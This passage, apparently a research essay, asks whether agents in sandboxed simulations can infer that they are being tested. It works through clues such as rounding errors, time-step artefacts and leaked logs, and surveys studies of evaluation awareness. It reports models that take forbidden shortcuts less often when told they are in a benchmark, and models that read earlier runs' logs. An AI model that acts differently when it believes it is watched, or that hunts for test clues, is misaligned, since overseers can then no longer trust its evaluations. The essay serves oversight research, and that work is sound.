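The proposal assumes that the agents' observations reveal little about the outside world. Whether that is true depends on which facts an agent is trying to infer.

### Four things an agent might infer

| What the agent might infer | Observations that could carry the information |
|---|---|
| The simulation's own rules | Anything that moves or changes inside it |
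| That it is in a simulation | Time steps, rounding errors, shortcuts in the computation |
| Facts about the builders | The choice of subject matter, constants and tasks |
| The physics of the real world | Recordings or figures that the builders copied from it |

The simulation's own rules are the easiest to find because the agent can experiment, its readings may have no noise, and a program produced everything it sees. Several laws can still fit one record of motion, but the agent can often make another record to help distinguish them.

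Rounding errors could be evidence that the world is a simulation. Many game engines store positions as 32-bit numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Between one and two metres from the origin along an axis, the smallest possible movement is then about a ten-millionth of a metre. At ten kilometres, it is about a millimetre. In between, it doubles whenever the distance passes a power of two. A law of nature could have this form, but it would be a strange one, and an observer who knows binary arithmetic could explain the pattern neatly as rounding.

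Computational shortcuts could also give agents a clue that their world is simulated. To save computation, Cannell wants the simulator to work out fine detail only where an agent is looking. If candles burned slightly faster when nobody watched them, agents could notice by comparing the stubs of a watched and an unwatched candle that had burned for the same time.

An agent needs the idea of a simulation before it can treat any of this as evidence for one. Cannell expects the agents to lack that idea, but concedes in a footnote that, even without computers, Plato vaguely anticipated it and some Gnostics believed something similar.

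Cannell worries more about religion. Agents that expect to be judged after death have a reason to behave well whatever their character, which would spoil the test. Many human cultures have arrived at such beliefs. The agents would be right that someone was judging them, but would have no evidence for it.

### A ball that falls in steps

A game engine typically moves a falling ball in small jumps, separated by a fixed time step dt. One common method updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position:

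v → v + g·dt

d → d + v·dt

Here v is the ball's downward speed and d is the distance it has fallen. If the ball starts from rest, its speed after k steps is k·g·dt, so it falls k·g·dt² during step k. Adding up n steps gives

d = g·dt²·(1 + 2 + … + n) = g·dt²·n(n + 1)/2

The elapsed time is t = n·dt, so this is the same as

d = ½gt² + ½g·t·dt

For a ball dropped from rest with g equal to 9.8 m/s², the exact parabola gives a fall of 4.900 metres in one second. A physics engine running at 60 steps a second moves the ball 4.982 metres. The extra 8.2 centimetres is the engine's error, equal to ½ × 9.8 × 1 × 1/60.

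An agent inside the simulation can find the step size without knowing g, by comparing two distances. On an exact parabola, a ball falls four times as far in twice the time. In the engine, it falls 1.266 metres in half a second, and the ratio of the two distances is about 3.9355. If half a second contains n steps, the ratio should be

2n(2n + 1) / n(n + 1) = 4 − 2/(n + 1)

The shortfall from four is 0.0645, and 2/0.0645 is 31, so n is 30 and each step lasts a sixtieth of a second. The units of length cancel out. An error of one millimetre in each distance would make n uncertain by only about 1.5.

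One drop is not quite enough to distinguish the engine's error from an accidental push, because in a world with continuous time, a ball pushed downwards at 8.2 centimetres per second would pass through exactly the same points. The agent could tell them apart by using a smooth slope on which the ball accelerates half as fast. The engine's error would also halve, but there would be no reason for an accidental push to change.

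The size of the error also depends on the method:

| How the engine updates the ball | Distance after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, in units of ½g·dt² |
|---|---|
| Speed first, then position | 2, 6, 12, 20 |
| Position first, then speed | 0, 2, 6, 12 |
| Position from the average of the old and new speeds | 1, 4, 9, 16 |
| Exact parabola | 1, 4, 9, 16 |

Averaging the speeds puts the ball exactly on the parabola at every step, so a builder can remove this clue with a small change to the code.

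Even when the agent finds the step size, it learns very little about the outside. The step is a sixtieth of a second in simulated time, so the developer could pause the program for a year between two steps and the agent would see the same fall. A world in which time really advanced in steps would also look the same. An agent raised in the simulation wouldn't recognise 60 steps a second as a common screen rate, as someone who plays video games would.

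### Constants can leak without the law

If the builder copied the value of g from the Earth, the agent can measure a real constant of the outside world, but it cannot tell whether the builder copied the number or made it up. It also learns nothing about the law behind the number, because gravity in the physics engine does not weaken with height or bend light. The engine would behave the same way if Einstein had been wrong, so footage from it cannot support general relativity.

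The same is true of outside physics in general. A program that runs correctly gives the same output on any computer, so the physics of the hardware makes no difference to what the agent sees. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. The simulation's existence is some evidence that the outside world allows computers, but the agent gains that evidence only once, and watching more balls fall adds nothing to it.

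A simulated world contains evidence of real physics when its builders copy data from reality. For example, the night sky of a fantasy world might use the calculated positions of the real planets. Those positions include the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so some of the best early evidence for general relativity would be visible from a world whose own gravity is constant.

A simulation's subject matter probably reveals more about its builders than any rounding error does. Cannell suggests a plot in which a young agent gains great powers and then either saves or destroys the world. An agent whose life followed this plot could reasonably ask who was testing it to see which it would choose.

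The simplest simbox that Cannell suggests is a text adventure run by a language model, and the assumption of ignorance looks weakest there. The language model was trained on physics textbooks and histories of computing, so if an agent asked an innkeeper why apples fall, the answer might include Newton. The developer would be relying on the language model to stay in character, because the box would contain the information the agent is supposed to lack.

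### Systems that already know physics

Ignorance of the outside world can protect a sandbox only if the system inside learned everything it knows there. Today's leading models learn from human text first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which general relativity describes. Such a model would still know general relativity after being moved into a sandbox with constant gravity, and filtering its training text has the difficulties already described.

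A developer who wanted an ignorant system would have to train it from scratch on restricted data, possibly a great deal of it. Cannell equates GPT-3's training text with about 5,000 years of human experience. A simulated society would have to produce a comparable amount of text before anyone could train a similar model on it. Future agents would need much less data if they learned as efficiently as people do, which Cannell's proposal more or less assumes.

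A model trained on human text doesn't have to invent the idea of a simulated test, because its training text describes many of them. It only has to infer whether it is in one, which is a single bit of information. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight outside a scenario's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

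### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure this ability is to ask the models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 ordinary uses. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, chosen from a list of 20. One question was whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like.

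Given one test transcript and one non-test transcript, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well the models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

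The models' ratings depended partly on which model wrote the transcript, a factor unrelated to testing. Every model rated ordinary transcripts written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in these ratings.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from deception tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff while another model simulated the tools' responses. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models everyday instructions that were dangerous in context, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The models either answered in one turn or controlled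 a robot step by step.

| Situation | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Deception tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
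| The original coding tasks | A mix of models | 0.76% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, single answer | Mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, step-by-step control | Mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% |

The robot figures cover only runs with visible reasoning, which the GPT models rarely provided. The images in Alt's simulator were not photorealistic, yet the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. The plot seems to have been a bigger clue than the images. In early versions, the hazard came immediately and models often suspected a test, so Alt added one or two harmless chores before the hazard appeared.

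A model that mentions a test may be guessing, since models occasionally mentioned tests even in the original coding tasks, which were real work. The replays were fairly convincing. OpenAI found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate in the replays as in real use. A judge model comparing each replay with the original mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 percent.

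Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer systems, where other language models generated the systems' responses. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated.

Models can also detect that they are being tested without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used linear probes to look for the difference between tests and real use inside 15 models. They found that the signal grows with model size as a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined distinguishes tests from real use in at least some layers.

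Whether a model believes it is being tested seems to be starting to affect what it does. In June 2026, Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. In November, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, drew attention to Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say how the choices changed.

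In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task's instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent without it. The line hardly affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. It also measures how the model reacts to being told about the test, which is easier than working out for itself that it is being tested.

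### Stray information in test environments

Much of the information a model receives in a test is unrelated to the simulated world. In early runs in ARIA's altered-physics worlds, the models could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to look at previous attempts instead of finding the rules by experiment. ARIA calls this "smart behaviour in an underspecified environment", since old logs are useful evidence. It then isolated the runs from one another and limited what the models could remember.

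The logs were not part of the simulated physics, so studying the worlds' laws would not have exposed this leak. The leak also contained far more information than a rounding error. Working out the step size from a falling ball takes some algebra, while a law can be written out in a single sentence of a log.

Less direct clues include folder names and the way a computer is set up. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives these as a reason why both people and models recognise tests more easily when the model works with files and tools than when it only chats. Such clues can be easy to remove in a chat, where typing errors and a casual remark such as "my teacher sent me this" made models much less likely to suspect a test. Making a whole computer look used takes more work.

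ARIA also raises the possibility that test worlds generated with the help of language models may unintentionally suit language models. A model might do well in such a world because it shares habits of thought with the designer, in which case the world would accidentally reveal information about its builders.

### Small leaks and missing variables

Yudkowsky's argument suggests that small leaks are enough, because an ideal learner gains something from any bit that is even slightly correlated with the outside, and a system that runs for a long time receives many bits. Cannell partly agrees, and grants in a footnote to the simbox proposal that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime of observations. But Cannell thinks this would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation uses, which the developers would notice, and that even then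 a well-designed simulation might leak too little information.

Against this, titotal argues that some deductions are impossible without the right observations, however intelligent the learner is. Combining small leaks works only if they provide different information. An agent that measures the step size a million times still knows only one number about its simulator. If the builders copied nothing from the outside that depends on relativity, the environment doesn't contain the variables needed to confirm general relativity.

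On real physics, titotal's side of the argument is much stronger. Small leaks are a more serious problem for other facts about the outside world. An agent needs little information to suspect that it is being simulated or tested, and the builders' own choices can supply that information. A developer can remove the clues that people think of, but has no list of all the clues a more capable agent might use.

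Sealing an agent in a simulation also limits its usefulness, because an agent that knows only a world of magic and villages could not do much work in ours. Cannell proposes taking the design that performed best in the simulations and training a new agent with that design on real data. The simulated agents can then stay ignorant of the real world, but the agent people use will learn about it from the start.
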